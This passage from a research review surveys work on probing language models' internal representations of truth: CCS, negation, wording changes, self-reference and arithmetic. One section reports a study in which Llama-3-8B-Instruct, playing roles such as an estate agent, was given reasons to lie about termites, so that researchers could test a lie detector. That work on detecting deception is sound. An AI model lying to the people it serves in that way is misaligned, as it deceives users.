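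The network computes the signal by comparing the attribute it has stored with the one in the text. After "France's capital", it retrieves "Paris". If the next token is "Paris", the stored and observed attributes largely cancel, but if it is "Rome", they leave a remainder. The network then rescales the whole activation to a fixed length. In a simplified version with two numbers, the first is the remainder and the second is the strength of the network's prediction that Churchill was "British". A true text might give (0, 1), which already has length 1. A false one might give (2, 1), which becomes about (0.89, 0.45) after rescaling, so the network gives "British" a lower probability. A linear probe on the second number would get 1 for both texts before rescaling, but 1 for the true text and 0.45 for the false one afterward.

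The same two phases appeared when the researchers trained transformers with two, five and nine layers on English sentences, pairing true sentences with true ones and false with false. Each model learned only one type of fact, such as where people work. So these experiments explain how a signal could arise within one subject, but not why a probe trained on numbers would work on Spanish words.

They also tested the idea on Llama-3-8B, which Meta had trained on ordinary text, by having it complete sentences about which language a person speaks. The probability it gave the correct language was 4.55 times lower after two false sentences than after two true ones. A linear classifier separated true from false sentences with over 95% accuracy at the middle and late layers. Adding a difference-of-means direction at layer 11 tended to raise the probability of the correct language, even after false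 sentences.

This fits the hypothesis better than Azaria and Mitchell's example, in which a falsehood makes a correction more likely. Both effects could exist in different kinds of text, and detecting a false sentence would help a model in either case. But Ravfogel and colleagues don't claim that Llama uses the mechanism they found in the small network. They call the small network a proof of concept and say its mechanism is probably not the only way such a signal could arise.

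On their account, the signal represents the most common claim, because the "true" attribute in the artificial language is the one that most often follows a subject in the training data. If most texts repeated that Napoleon was unusually short, a network of this kind would treat the myth as true and become less confident after reading his real height. Levinstein and Herrmann argued that tracking truth could help a model predict text, but this mechanism helps by tracking what most texts agree on, which matches the truth only where most texts are right.

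### Models after Llama 3

Researchers have found related signals in models newer than Llama-3-8B. In studies described earlier, Gekhman and colleagues found one in Gemma 2 9B, Villuri and colleagues in Qwen3, and Poulis and colleagues in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, where the signal at some layers was strong but not general.

These models have fewer than 10 billion parameters, so their results provide little evidence about whether the signal keeps becoming more general as models grow, as it seemed to in LLaMA-2. To test that, researchers would need to repeat the transfer and steering experiments on several sizes of a recent model family.

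## What probes may be reading instead of truth

A probe can learn any property that matches its training labels. Most truth datasets contain settled facts, for which truth coincides with several other properties. "Paris is in France" is true, but it is also widely believed, easy to look up online and often written, while "Paris is in Peru" is none of these. A probe that separates the two sentences could be detecting any of these four properties. The evidence fits each hypothesis equally well, so it can't show which is right, a problem known as underdetermination.

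### Rival properties and how to separate them

Higher accuracy on the same kind of sentence does little to show that a probe detects truth rather than popular belief. A probe that perfectly detects popular belief will misclassify only the sentences that popular belief gets wrong. Poulis and colleagues tested their probes on 478 city sentences. If popular belief were wrong about five of these, a probe for popular belief would still score 99%. On a test set containing only sentences that popular belief gets wrong, it would score 0%, while a perfect truth probe would score 100%.

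Each rival property needs its own kind of test data.

| Rival property | Data that would separate it from truth | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Widely believed | Popular myths and their corrections | "Napoleon was unusually short" |
| Accepted by experts | Textbook claims, with new evidence in the prompt that refutes them | A recommended drug, after trial data showing that it doesn't work |
| Easy to look up online | Facts that the model can work out but nobody has posted | "48,271 plus 3,906 is 52,177" |
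| Often written | True sentences that few people would write | "Paris is not in Peru" |
| Asserted by someone in the text | Statements with a speaker whose opinion is random | A negative film review that "Alice" calls positive |
| About familiar things | Statements with fictional or invented names | "Gotham City is in New Jersey" |

Probe results on common myths can be hard to interpret, because a probe for belief should follow what the model takes to be true. If a probe scores the myth that Napoleon was short as true, it may be detecting popular belief, or the model may believe the myth. To tell these apart, researchers need independent evidence that the model knows Napoleon's real height, such as correct answers to several differently worded questions. Sums avoid part of this difficulty, because a model that reliably adds long numbers presumably knows the answers, and few of those sums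 appear in its training text.

A defender of truth probes can reply that a network would gain little by computing most of these rivals. Tracking truth can help a model predict text, but tracking a compound property such as "true and easy to look up" has no obvious further use. Herrmann and Levinstein point out that language models already seem to represent directions and colours, so it would not be strange if they represented truth too. Anyone who proposes a rival also has to explain why probes trained on number comparisons work on Spanish translations.

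The reply is much less convincing against the possibility that probes detect popular belief, because whether a claim is widely believed is a simple property that applies to every subject and helps predict what people write. In the small network that Ravfogel and colleagues studied, the signal followed the most common claim. Marks and Tegmark's control for likely text doesn't rule out popular belief either, because a widely believed claim can appear in an unlikely sentence.

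### What a search for consistency finds

Contrast-consistent search (CCS) uses no labels, but it may also find a feature other than truth. It searches for a feature that satisfies certain consistency properties. Burns and colleagues argued that truth satisfies these properties and that few other features in a language model are likely to. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023) proved in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* that every yes-or-no property of a question can satisfy them perfectly.

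For the proof, take any property of questions and let $h$ be 1 for questions that have it and 0 for the rest. Now consider a probe that gives the "Yes" version of each question the probability $h$ and the "No" version $1-h$. Its two CCS losses are

$$L_{\text{consistency}}=\big[h-(1-(1-h))\big]^2=0, \qquad L_{\text{confidence}}=\min\{h,\,1-h\}^2=0$$

The second term is zero because, for every question, either $h$ or $1-h$ is 0. The property could be whether the question contains the letter "m". The probe would answer yes to "Are cats mammals?" and "Is Lima in France?", and no to "Is Paris in Peru?". Its loss would be as low as possible even though one of these three answers is wrong.

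A second theorem covers probes that give intermediate probabilities. CCS doesn't determine which of its two groups of questions is "yes", and Farquhar and colleagues show that this ambiguity exists for each question separately. Suppose a probe gives the two versions of a question 0.9 and 0.2. Replacing these with 0.1 and 0.8 changes the probe's answer from yes to no but leaves the loss the same, provided that the confidence loss treats probabilities near 0 and near 1 alike. (The original version didn't, and Farquhar and colleagues corrected it.) Changing answers in this way can turn any probe into one that sorts the questions in any way, without affecting its loss.

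These theorems don't show that CCS will find such probes in practice. As Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge, a linear probe can detect the letter "m" only if the activations encode it in a suitable way. So the property CCS finds depends on what is prominent in the activations.

The researchers tested this mainly on Chinchilla, a Google DeepMind model with 70 billion parameters. They gave it film reviews and asked whether each was positive or negative. In the altered version, half of the prompts, chosen at random, ended with "Banana" and the other half with "Shed". They trained CCS probes from 50 random starting points and also used two other methods that need no labels, principal component analysis and k-means clustering.

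All three methods classified the reviews well without the added words, but their accuracy fell to 50%, which is chance, when the words were included. Principal component analysis and k-means instead separated the reviews with "Banana" from those with "Shed", and many of the CCS probes did so with 100% accuracy.

Real datasets rarely contain anything like this, so the researchers next added an opinion. The prompt introduced Alice as an expert on film reviews and stated, at random, that she thought the review was positive or negative. All three methods mostly predicted Alice's opinion and ignored the review. T5-FLAN-XXL, a Google model further trained to follow instructions, was more resistant, and the researchers had to repeat Alice's opinion several times to get a clear effect.

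In a third experiment, the task was to identify a text's topic. Earlier examples in the prompt showed Alice giving wrong answers about companies because she disliked capitalism, but the prompt never gave her opinion of the new text. When the new text was about a company, almost half of the CCS probes for Chinchilla gave the wrong answer that Alice would have given, though they did well on other topics. The other two methods mostly gave the right answer, and T5-FLAN-XXL showed no such effect.

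The experiments with Alice matter more for belief than the one with random words. A model can better predict text from the internet if it represents what different political groups, cultures and famous people believe. Each set of beliefs may be about as consistent as the model's own, so Farquhar and colleagues expect methods that add further consistency requirements to have the same difficulty.

The probes may not have detected Alice's opinion, however. In the second experiment, each prompt ended with "I think it is positive" or "I think it is negative". Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge that a probe could predict Alice's opinion just by detecting whether this last word matched the one in the sentence about her. The third experiment is harder to explain this way, but its effect was less consistent.

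Farquhar and colleagues also used TruthfulQA, a set of questions designed around common misconceptions, which is close to the data needed to separate truth from popular belief. With a plain prompt, the methods without labels did poorly on Chinchilla, and plots of its activations showed no clusters of true and false answers. Accuracy improved when the prompt began with an instruction to interpret questions literally and avoid common myths. Farquhar and colleagues argue that this instruction should make no difference to a method that detects knowledge. But a defender could say that the instruction clarifies the question, because without it a model might reasonably interpret "What happens if you break a mirror?" as a question about a superstition.

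Farquhar and colleagues also found that CCS and principal component analysis agreed more often than two independent methods with the same accuracy would. Principal component analysis doesn't use consistency between "yes" and "no", so this suggests that the consistency loss contributes little. Much of CCS's success may come from pairing the two versions of each question.

The best defence of truth probes is that these results count against CCS and similar methods, but not against the existence of a truth signal. In the plots for the "Banana" experiment, positive and negative reviews still formed visible groups, though less prominent ones. A logistic probe trained with labels worked well in all the experiments, although its accuracy was measured on its training data. Labels stop a probe from learning "Banana" instead of the review's sentiment, but it could still learn popular belief instead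 of truth if the two never differ in the labelled statements.

### Unfamiliar wording

If a probe detects truth, changes that leave a statement's meaning intact should not affect its output much. In *LLM Knowledge is Brittle*, Haller and colleagues (2025) added typos or stray punctuation to statements, reordered the words to sound like Yoda from Star Wars, negated the statements and translated them, then measured how well probes could separate true from false.

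They measured how unfamiliar the new versions were using perplexity, which is lower the better a model predicts a text. To check this measure, they searched the training data of OLMo, a model whose training data is public. Statements whose six-word sequences were more common in that data tended to have lower perplexity, with a correlation of −0.69.

For most models, the AUROC fell as perplexity rose. Haller and colleagues fitted a line to this trend, and a more negative slope means a faster fall. The table shows results for three Llama chat models on simple true and false sentences. The probe is a small neural network like Azaria and Mitchell's. For the last column, the researchers asked the model whether each statement was correct and used the probability of its answer.

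| Model | Probe's AUROC on the original sentences | Slope for the probe | Slope for the model's own verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.94 | −0.45 | −0.71 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.96 | about −0.45 | −0.64 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.98 | −1.53 | −0.37 |

The largest model had the best probe on the original sentences and the steepest decline, but slopes are hard to compare across models. A stronger model may assign the same typo a higher probability, so the same drop in AUROC can produce a steeper line. A line can also be flat because the probe was weak to begin with. Llama 3.2 1B started at an AUROC of only 0.59, which left little room to fall, so Haller and colleagues excluded it from their comparison of sizes. Gemma 3 4B had the flattest line, at −0.07.

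Perhaps the altered statements were harder to understand. A typo in a city's name could leave a model unsure which city is meant, and its belief about the city would then have no effect on how it processed the sentence. This explanation fits the two smaller models, whose own verdicts lost accuracy at least as fast as the probe did. But the 70-billion-parameter model's verdicts lost much less accuracy than the probe did, so it apparently still had information about truth that the probe could no longer detect.

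The decline was not limited to facts the model knew poorly. Haller and colleagues repeated the test on MMLU, a collection of exam questions, using only those that Llama 3.1 8B had answered correctly in their original form. The probe's slope was −0.67 on these questions, compared with −0.53 on the full set.

The slope varied widely between subjects. For the same model, it was −0.57 in sociology and −2.04 in high-school world history, although the probe's initial AUROC was about 0.8 in both. The history items were on average more than ten times as long, which may explain part of the difference.

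Familiarity doesn't explain all of the results. Translation barely changed the perplexity but reduced the AUROC more than the other alterations did, whereas negation affected neither. Some of the alterations were also artificial, since few users put punctuation marks in the middle of words. Haller and colleagues say that rare but natural phrasings would make a better test, but are hard to generate automatically without changing the meaning. Their results show that typos and translation can hide the truth signal from a probe, but not how well the signal survives an ordinary paraphrase.

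### Statements that are neither true nor false

A probe with only two categories also has to classify statements about which the model knows nothing. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad (2025), in *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models*, argue that a model may have enough support for a statement, enough support for its negation, or too little for either. They reject three assumptions that they find in earlier work:

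1. **Truth and falsehood are opposite ends of one line.** A probe that assumes this has to treat "The city of Staakess is located in Marbate", whose names are invented, as true or false to some degree.
2. **Human labels match what the model knows.** "The city of Bissau is in Congo" is false, but a model that had never encountered Bissau would have no information about it. A score of 0.5 is also ambiguous, because either the model may be uncertain or the probe may be unable to read its activations.
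3. **The last token carries the truth signal.** In "The city of Riga is in Latvia", nothing is true or false until "Latvia". Yet earlier probes can give confident verdicts on tokens such as "the" and "city".

Their own method, sAwMIL, starts with the activations for every token in a statement. A first classifier learns which tokens best distinguish, for example, true statements from all others. The method keeps the highest-scoring tokens that also belong to the part completing the statement, such as "Latvia", and trains a linear classifier on them. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad do this three times, to separate true statements from the rest, false statements from the rest, and "neither" statements from the rest. They then rescale the three scores and turn them into probabilities:

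$$p_k=\frac{e^{z_k}}{e^{z_{\text{true}}}+e^{z_{\text{false}}}+e^{z_{\text{neither}}}}$$

where $z_k$ is the rescaled score for category $k$. Scores of 2 for true, 0 for false and 1 for neither would give probabilities of 0.67, 0.09 and 0.24.

Conformal prediction converts a probe's output into a set of possible labels for a statement. The researcher chooses how often the set should contain the correct label, such as at least 90% of the time. A set with one label is a confident classification, a set with several is an uncertain one, and an empty set means the statement is too unusual to classify.

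Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad tested 16 open-weight models, both base and chat, on statements about the locations of cities, the uses of drugs and the meanings of words. They report that common probes did not provide a reliable, transferable direction, and sometimes did worse than asking the model. They also found that the models did not encode truth and falsehood as opposites, and that they encoded a third signal distinct from both.

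The lack of symmetry affects what kind of belief the signal could represent. Herrmann and Levinstein's coherence test requires the credences for a statement and its negation to sum to 1. If a model has equally little support for "Staakess is in Marbate" and for its negation, the two amounts will sum to less than 1, and the signal would resemble a measure of evidence more than a credence. A defender of credences could answer that a model with no evidence should give each statement 0.5, and that the third signal records how little evidence supports that number.

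sAwMIL doesn't fully avoid the second of the three assumptions. Its classifiers still learn from human labels, and its guarantee concerns how often the set contains the human label, which may differ from what the model takes to be true.

The third signal also has a simpler possible explanation. All the "neither" statements contained invented names, so the probe may have detected unfamiliar words. *Representational Stability of Truth in Large Language Models* (Dies, Maynard and colleagues, 2025) compares statements like these with statements about well-known fictional things, such as "The city of Bikini Bottom is located in the Pacific Ocean". The fictional statements aren't true of the real world either, but a model has probably read about their subjects. Across 16 models from the Gemma, Llama, Mistral and Qwen families, the activations for the two kinds of statement occupied different regions.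 So if there is a signal for "neither", it isn't the same for all such statements, and familiarity seems to account for at least part of it.

### Changing what counts as true

Dies and colleagues also tested how much a probe's boundary depends on the researcher's definition of truth. They used sAwMIL to train a probe to separate true statements from all others. Then they relabelled the invented statements as true, retrained the probe on the same activations, and counted how many of its verdicts changed. They did the same with the fictional statements.

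Relabelling the invented statements changed up to 40% of the verdicts on word definitions, the subject most affected, while relabelling the fictional ones changed at most 8.2%. This suggests that a model separates familiar fiction from fact more clearly than it separates invented statements from fact.

Dies and colleagues reported much smaller changes in a later version of the study, which used 21 models and more closely matched invented names. This time they counted only retractions, where a probe classifies a true statement as true before the relabelling but not after it. For the median model, fewer than 2% of the statements about cities were retracted, fewer than 4% of those about drugs and fewer than 8% of those about words. These medians are not directly comparable with the earlier 40%, which was the maximum for word definitions across 16 models.

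The models' own answers were far less stable. When Dies and colleagues made matching changes to the models' context and had them choose from a fixed set of answers, the median retraction rate for claims about cities was 51% to 53% with invented statements and 17% to 27% with fictional ones. Many of the retracted statements were ambiguous or obscure. One placed Lima in the United States, which is true of Lima, Ohio, but not of the better-known Lima in Peru.

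Any classifier follows its labels to some extent, and relabelling doesn't change the model or its activations, so a boundary that moves when a researcher changes the labels doesn't by itself show that probes fail to detect truth. A probe trained to classify "Norminsk is in Jamoates" as true detects a different property. The small shifts in the later version are mild evidence for a truth signal, since even deliberately wrong labels for one group of statements had little effect on the others. They don't show that the signal is for truth, because a boundary between popular and unpopular claims could be just as steady.

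### Sentences about the probe itself

Jansma argues in *Truth is not a direction* that no probe can fully capture truth, however well researchers train it. Jansma adapts a result by the logician Alfred Tarski, who showed that a sufficiently expressive language can't define truth for all of its own sentences. Jansma's example of a sentence that a probe can't score correctly is "The truth probe's score for this sentence evaluates to FALSE."

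A sentence can describe a probe's output for that same sentence as FALSE. If the output is TRUE, the description is wrong, so the sentence is false. If the output is FALSE, the description is correct, so the sentence is true. The probe is wrong either way, so no probe can classify every sentence correctly in a language that can describe the probe and its outputs, as English can. This holds whether or not the probe uses a single direction.

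Allowing scores between 0 and 1 solves only the simplest version of the liar paradox. If "This sentence is not true" has a score of $x$, it should also have a score of $1-x$, so $x=0.5$. But "This sentence has a truth score less than 0.5" has no consistent score. If it scores below 0.5, it is true and should score high, and if it scores 0.5 or above, it is false and should score low.

The argument is sound, but it requires a sentence whose truth depends on the probe's score for that same sentence, and ordinary factual statements aren't like that. Paris is in France whatever score a probe gives to "Paris is in France", so a probe can correctly classify that sentence and every other sentence about cities, drugs or Spanish words without contradiction. Tarski's result likewise allows a richer language to define truth for a simpler one that contains no statements about its own truth.

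The same construction works on people. Ann can't correctly judge the sentence "Ann will judge this sentence to be false", but this doesn't show that she has no beliefs or that a psychologist can't discover them. A probe for belief also only has to match what the model takes to be true, even if the model is wrong, and a model may have no settled view of such a sentence. Jansma accepts that truth probes are useful, and notes that similar results have not seriously held back mathematics.

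Jansma also tried the argument on Qwen3.5-4B, a small Alibaba model, using a logistic probe trained on 120 sentences. The probe's scores for paradoxical self-referring sentences varied widely, with no clear pattern. It accurately scored "This sentence is written in English", so self-reference alone was not the cause. On 36 ordinary test sentences, the probe was 94% accurate. Its only errors were on arithmetic, such as "five times seven is thirty-five", which the paradox does not explain.

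## Negation, logic and calculation

Anyone who believes "Paris is in France" should disbelieve "Paris is not in France", so a probe that detects belief should label one sentence true and the other false. This is the simplest part of Herrmann and Levinstein's coherence test, and the early truth probes failed it.

### Probes that failed on "not"

Azaria and Mitchell's classifier lost much of its accuracy when Levinstein and Herrmann tested it on LLaMA 30B with negated sentences. They first trained it on affirmative sentences about other topics, then negated the test sentences, so that "The earth orbits the sun" became "The earth doesn't orbit the sun". In a second version, they also trained it on the affirmative originals of the test sentences and on negated sentences from a different topic. The ranges below cover three late layers.

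| Topic | Affirmative sentences | Negated sentences, trained on affirmative ones only | Negated sentences, with the extra training data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scientific facts | 81–83% | 37–41% | 53–60% |
| Companies | 72–77% | 43–56% | 57–63% |

About half of the negated sentences were true, so guessing would score about 50%. The classifier scored 37%, and reversing all its verdicts would have given 63%. The activations contained some information about the truth of negated sentences, but the classifier tended to label true ones false and false ones true. The last column shows a more serious failure. For scientific facts, the classifier had been trained on the affirmative originals with their labels, along with 550 negated sentences about companies, and it was still only slightly better than guessing.

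Levinstein and Herrmann also tried contrast-consistent search (CCS), which needs no labels, on pairs of a sentence and its negation. At the last layer, the probe gave affirmative sentences an average score of 0.97 and negated ones 0.04, although only about half of each were true, so it had learned to detect "not". Subtracting each group's average, as Burns and colleagues do, should have prevented this but didn't. Accuracy was between 50% and 57%, and the scoring method makes 50% the minimum.

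Levinstein and Herrmann concluded that the probes had probably found a feature that matched truth only in sentences like those used for training. But a result well below chance could also occur because the activations encode truth along with something else that reverses the probe's output.

### A direction that flips

Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler developed this explanation in *Truth is Universal*. They recorded activations at layer 12 of Llama-3-8B-Instruct for affirmative and negated sentences on six topics, and approximated each activation $a$ as

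$$a = \mu + \tau\,t_G + \tau p\,t_P$$

Here $\mu$ is the average activation for that set of sentences, $\tau$ is 1 for a true sentence and −1 for a false one, and $p$ is 1 for an affirmative sentence and −1 for a negated one. The general truth direction $t_G$ points from false to true for both affirmative and negated sentences. The polarity-sensitive direction $t_P$ points from false to true for affirmative sentences and the opposite way for negated ones.

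| Sentence | Truth | Activation minus $\mu$ |
|---|---|---|
| Paris is in France | true | $t_G + t_P$ |
| Paris is in Peru | false | $-t_G - t_P$ |
| Paris is not in Peru | true | $t_G - t_P$ |
| Paris is not in France | false | $-t_G + t_P$ |

In the first two rows, the directions always change together. A probe trained only on affirmative sentences can't separate them, so it will tend to point along their sum, $t_G + t_P$. Its score for a true negated sentence is then

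$$(t_G+t_P)\cdot(t_G-t_P)=|t_G|^2-|t_P|^2$$

The score is positive if the general direction is longer and negative if the polarity-sensitive one is. Poulis and colleagues estimated how much of the truth-related variance each direction explains in each layer of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Truth-related variance is the variation that remains after removing differences between topics and averaging out what is unrelated to truth. To calculate the score, the table uses each direction's share of this variance as its squared length.

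| Layer | Share for $t_G$ | Share for $t_P$ | Score of a true affirmative sentence | Score of a true negated sentence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 0.10 | 0.38 | 0.10 + 0.38 = 0.48 | 0.10 − 0.38 = −0.28 |
| 12 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 + 0.33 = 0.66 | 0.33 − 0.33 = 0 |

False sentences get the same scores as true ones, but with the opposite sign. At layer 7, the probe ranks false negated sentences above true ones, which explains why Poulis and colleagues found AUROCs close to 0 at layers 4 to 10. At layer 12, true and false negated sentences get the same score, so the probe performs at chance. By layer 16, the general direction explains more of the variance than the other direction, and a probe trained on affirmative sentences also starts to work on negated ones.

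This idealised calculation assumes that the two directions are at right angles and that every sentence fits the formula exactly. It also ignores the variance that neither direction explains, about half of the total at layer 7 and a third at layer 12. A logistic probe also may not point exactly along the sum. The signs of the scores are therefore more reliable than their sizes.

### How general the general direction is

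The direction $t_G$ separated true from false sentences well for both kinds of sentence, with an AUROC of 0.98. Bürger and colleagues found the same two directions in four other chat models, the largest of which was Gemma-2-27B. Later papers tested a smaller and a larger model. In *The Anatomy of a Truth Direction*, Vicidomini (2026) found that a direction taken from affirmative sentences in Qwen2.5-1.5B had an AUROC of 0.98 on affirmative sentences but 0.08 on negated ones. The general direction reached 0.95 on the negated sentences. *Social Priors* (2026) reports an AUROC of 1.0 within each kind of sentence for a general direction in Qwen3-32B.

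Researchers fit $t_G$ to both affirmative and negated sentences, so its success on both isn't surprising. A sceptic could say that the model has one marker for affirmative sentences and another for negated ones, and that $t_G$ is just their average. Researchers could use two separate probes, since it is easy to tell whether a model has read an affirmative or a negated sentence. *"Not" is Not Lost in Translation* (2026) reports that probes on the middle layers of several multilingual models, including Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3.5-9B, detected negation perfectly.

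Bürger and colleagues' best reply to this uses number comparisons, which they left out of the training data. True and false sentences such as "Eighty-eight is smaller than ninety-five" separated along $t_G$ but not along $t_P$, so the model seems to represent them as neither affirmative nor negated. If the model had only one marker for affirmative sentences and another for negated ones, there would be no obvious reason for $t_G$ to work here. A classifier based on $t_G$ got 98% of the "larger than" sentences right and 99% of the "smaller than" ones. It did almost as well on German translations as on the English originals.

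Their classifier uses $t_G$ together with a direction that detects negation, because negated sentences need a slightly different threshold. Choosing thresholds remained difficult. In one test, $t_G$ ranked every true city sentence above every false one, but the classifier called about 200 false sentences true because the threshold it had learned from other topics was wrong for cities.

Bürger and colleagues then tested the classifier on a model's own replies. Llama-3-8B-Instruct played roles such as an estate agent, with or without a reason to lie about termites. The classifier, which they had trained only on simple factual sentences, was right about 94% of 104 clear-cut replies, compared with 79% for logistic regression. It might have been detecting the motive to lie instead of the lie. It was 82% accurate on honest replies from scenarios with such a motive, but there were only six of those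 replies.

### Whether the fault lies in the model or the layer

Bao, Zhang and colleagues attribute the failures on negation to the language model. In *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025), they trained four kinds of probe on affirmative sentences about six topics and tested them on the negated versions, using eight Llama models. They counted an AUROC above 0.5 on a topic as a success. The probes succeeded on no topics for the two Llama-2-7B models, four for the Llama-2-13B and Llama-3.1-8B models, five for the base Llama-3.1-70B, and all six for its chat version. In the stronger models, the kind of probe made little difference. They conclude that more capable models represent truth more consistently.

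An AUROC just above 0.5 is a low bar for success. Each model was also probed at only one layer, the one where true and false sentences separated most, which was layer 12 for the base version of Llama-3.1-8B. In Poulis and colleagues' data for the chat version, the two directions are equally strong at that layer, so the formula would predict mixed results across topics. Probing the same model at a slightly later layer might have given better results.

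Poulis and colleagues consider the pair of directions a stage in the model's processing rather than a fixed property of how it represents truth. This qualifies Bürger and colleagues' claim that the pair is universal, but it is encouraging for anyone looking for a truth signal, because the general direction is the one that persists into later layers.

*How Language Models Process Negation* (Zhou, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) examines prompts such as "An animal that is not an amphibian is a". In Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, attention first carries information about "not" to the word it negates. Attention in the middle layers then passes on a representation of the whole negated phrase. For "not gas", this representation favours words such as "liquid" and "solid". A probe on an early layer may therefore measure activations from before the model has finished processing the sentence.

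A model can process "not" correctly and still give the wrong answer. Zhou and colleagues compared the probabilities that models gave to a right and a wrong continuation of each prompt. Llama-3.1-8B gave the right one a higher probability in 95% of the prompts without a negation but only 51% of those with one. Some models completed "An animal that cannot fly is a" with "bird". Yet adding the negation shifted Llama's relative probabilities in the right direction 97% of the time. The researchers then blocked attention in the later layers from bringing in information from earlier words, apart from an uninformative start token. At the best cut-off layer, accuracy on the negated prompts rose to 68%. Late attention had apparently been promoting familiar associations, such as the one between flying and birds.

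These prompts ask for a completion rather than a judgment about whether a statement is true, so they don't test the truth signal directly. But they show that an internal process can handle the negation correctly even when the model's answer is wrong. A representationalist could count that process as evidence that the model has beliefs, but an interpretationist would give more weight to its answer, "bird".

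### "And", "or" and answers to questions

Bao and colleagues next trained probes on single statements, both affirmative and negated, and tested them on pairs joined by "and" or "or". In Llama-3.1-8B, all the probes did better than chance on both kinds of pair. They did noticeably better on "and" than on "or" for three of the six topics, which may mean that "or" is harder for the model to interpret.

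These scores don't establish that the model computed how the connecting word affects the truth of the whole sentence, because the probe may only have detected how many of the two parts were true.

| Sentence | True parts | Truth of the whole |
|---|---|---|
| Paris is in France and Lima is in Peru | 2 | true |
| Paris is in France and Lima is in France | 1 | false |
| Paris is in France or Lima is in France | 1 | true |
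| Paris is in Peru or Lima is in France | 0 | false |

The true conjunction has more true parts than the false one, and the same holds for the disjunctions. The counting probe would therefore get an AUROC of 1 on each set separately. It would fail only if researchers mixed the two sets, because the sentences in the middle rows have the same number of true parts but differ in truth value. Bürger and colleagues came closer to this test by applying one trained classifier to both sets and measuring its accuracy, which was higher than that of logistic regression or CCS.

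Bao and colleagues ruled out the possibility that the probes create the signal themselves. They replaced the weights of Llama-3.1-8B with random numbers and trained the same probes on sentences about animals. AUROCs fell from 1.0 to between 0.50 and 0.58.

Bao and colleagues found that the probes also transferred from statements to answers, testing them on multiple-choice exam questions from MMLU and trivia questions from TriviaQA. The probes usually did better when the prompt began with a few worked examples, and it hardly mattered whether some of those examples were wrong. On the exam questions, probes trained on simple facts generally ranked answers better than probes trained on exam questions, which is evidence that they had learned more than the style of their training sentences.

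The researchers had the model write 20 answers to each trivia question and kept those that the probe scored above 0.5. This raised the share of correct answers from 55% to 64%. The probe accepted 80% of the answers, so only about 20% of those it rejected were correct. It was good at picking answers to discard, but more than a third of the answers it kept were wrong.

### Counting and arithmetic

Poulis and colleagues tested whether the truth signal is still present when judging a statement takes several steps. They used nine sets of sentences, three of them from Marks and Tegmark. For each set, they trained a probe at every layer of two Llama and two Gemma chat models with 2 to 9 billion parameters. The table shows when the signal appears in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct.

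| Task | Example | Layers where the signal appears |
|---|---|---|
| One fact | The city of Paris is in France. | early |
| Negation | The city of Paris is not in Australia. | early to middle |
| Conjunction | Paris is in France and Dortmund is in Germany. | early to middle |
| Count among two | Exactly 2 of the following cities are in France: Paris, Marseille. | early to middle |
| Count among five | Exactly 2 of the following cities are in Germany: Athens, Paris, Munich, Beijing, Dortmund. | late |
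| Two counts among six | Of Athens, Paris, Munich, Beijing, Berlin and Boston, exactly 2 are in Germany and 1 is in Greece. | late |
| One operation | 37 + 15 = 52. | late |
| Two operations | (37 + 15) − 4 = 48. | late |
| Three operations | (37 + 15)/(12 − 8) = 13. | late |

The probes were almost perfect on the first four tasks. The two-city counting task was probably easy because the model can check each city separately, as it would for a conjunction, without keeping a tally. With five cities, the best AUROC fell to about 0.8. Most of this drop had already occurred at three cities, so the difficulty seems to start when the model has to count.

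Probes did even worse when transferred to tasks harder than those they were trained on. At layer 25, a probe trained on counts among two cities had an AUROC of only 0.57 on counts among five, compared with 0.82 for a probe trained on counts among five. In arithmetic, a probe trained on single operations did well on new sums of the same kind, much worse on two operations and worse again on three. A probe trained on two operations still stayed below 0.65 on three. All four models had similar difficulty with the harder factual tasks.

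### Asking the model to judge

Most truth-probing studies show the model a bare sentence. Poulis and colleagues also put "Is the following correct?" before each sentence and "Answer:" after it, and trained new probes on the activation at the end. For the three simplest factual tasks, the resulting directions were almost perpendicular to the ones from bare sentences. Differently worded instructions produced directions similar to one another.

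The instruction also improved some kinds of transfer. For a probe trained on single-operation sums, it raised the average AUROC on the three simplest factual tasks from 0.96 to 1.0 at layer 25. Probes trained on two-operation sums had transferred weakly to these tasks without the instruction but averaged 0.96 with it. The harder counting tasks remained difficult for the probes. In the Gemma models, the instruction mainly improved transfer from counting tasks to simple facts.

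This effect needed both the question and the cue to reply; extra words alone don't explain it. When the researchers replaced the question with "Read the following sentence" or the nonsense "Green table running bright", keeping "Answer:" at the end, the direction changed somewhat, but transfer stayed much as it was for bare sentences. When they kept the question but removed "Answer", the direction was close to the one for bare sentences.

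The probe may transfer better after "Answer:" because it detects the reply the model is about to give, and "yes" is the same reply whether the question is about a sum or a city. If so, the probe detects a verdict that the model forms when asked for one, and its success would be weak evidence that the model judges sentences it merely reads.

### A missing notion of truth or an unfinished calculation

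The failures on multi-step statements could mean that the model has no general notion of truth, only separate markers for particular kinds of sentence. Or the model may have such a notion but not yet have computed whether the statement is true. Someone who glances at "(37 + 15)/(12 − 8) = 14" may not know whether it is correct, but that doesn't mean they don't understand truth. The model is in a similar position because it has to finish the calculation within its 32 layers, without writing anything down. A rough estimate won't help much, since the false answers were wrong by at most 10.

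The arithmetic signal appears late, which fits the idea that the model has to finish the calculation first. The transfer from sums to cities fits this too. A probe trained on sums such as "37 + 15 = 52" reached 0.96 on simple factual tasks, which should not have happened if the model represented truth in arithmetic and geography in unrelated ways. It seems that once the model has computed a sum, it represents the truth of the result in much the same way as that of a fact it recalls.

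Missing knowledge seems to have a similar effect when a model recalls facts. Vicidomini used pairs of sentences such as "The Sun is a star" and "The Sun is a planet" to find a single direction in Qwen2.5-1.5B that separates true sentences from false ones. Its AUROC was 0.94 on 45 pairs of common facts that the model could reproduce, but 0.79 on a set of more obscure facts. The model could complete only 32% of a sample of 200 from the obscure set. The two sets also differ in other ways, so this result is only suggestive.

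The counting results are harder to explain as an unfinished calculation. Poulis and colleagues argue that the model's inability to count can't explain the poor transfer, because a probe trained on five-city counts reached 0.82, so the activations did contain information about the answer. A defender of a general truth signal can reply that this information may be only part of a calculation. For example, the activations might indicate that the stated number looks too high without representing the sentence as true or false. Poulis and colleagues acknowledge that their probes may have learned task-specific features, and that the harder sentences were also longer.

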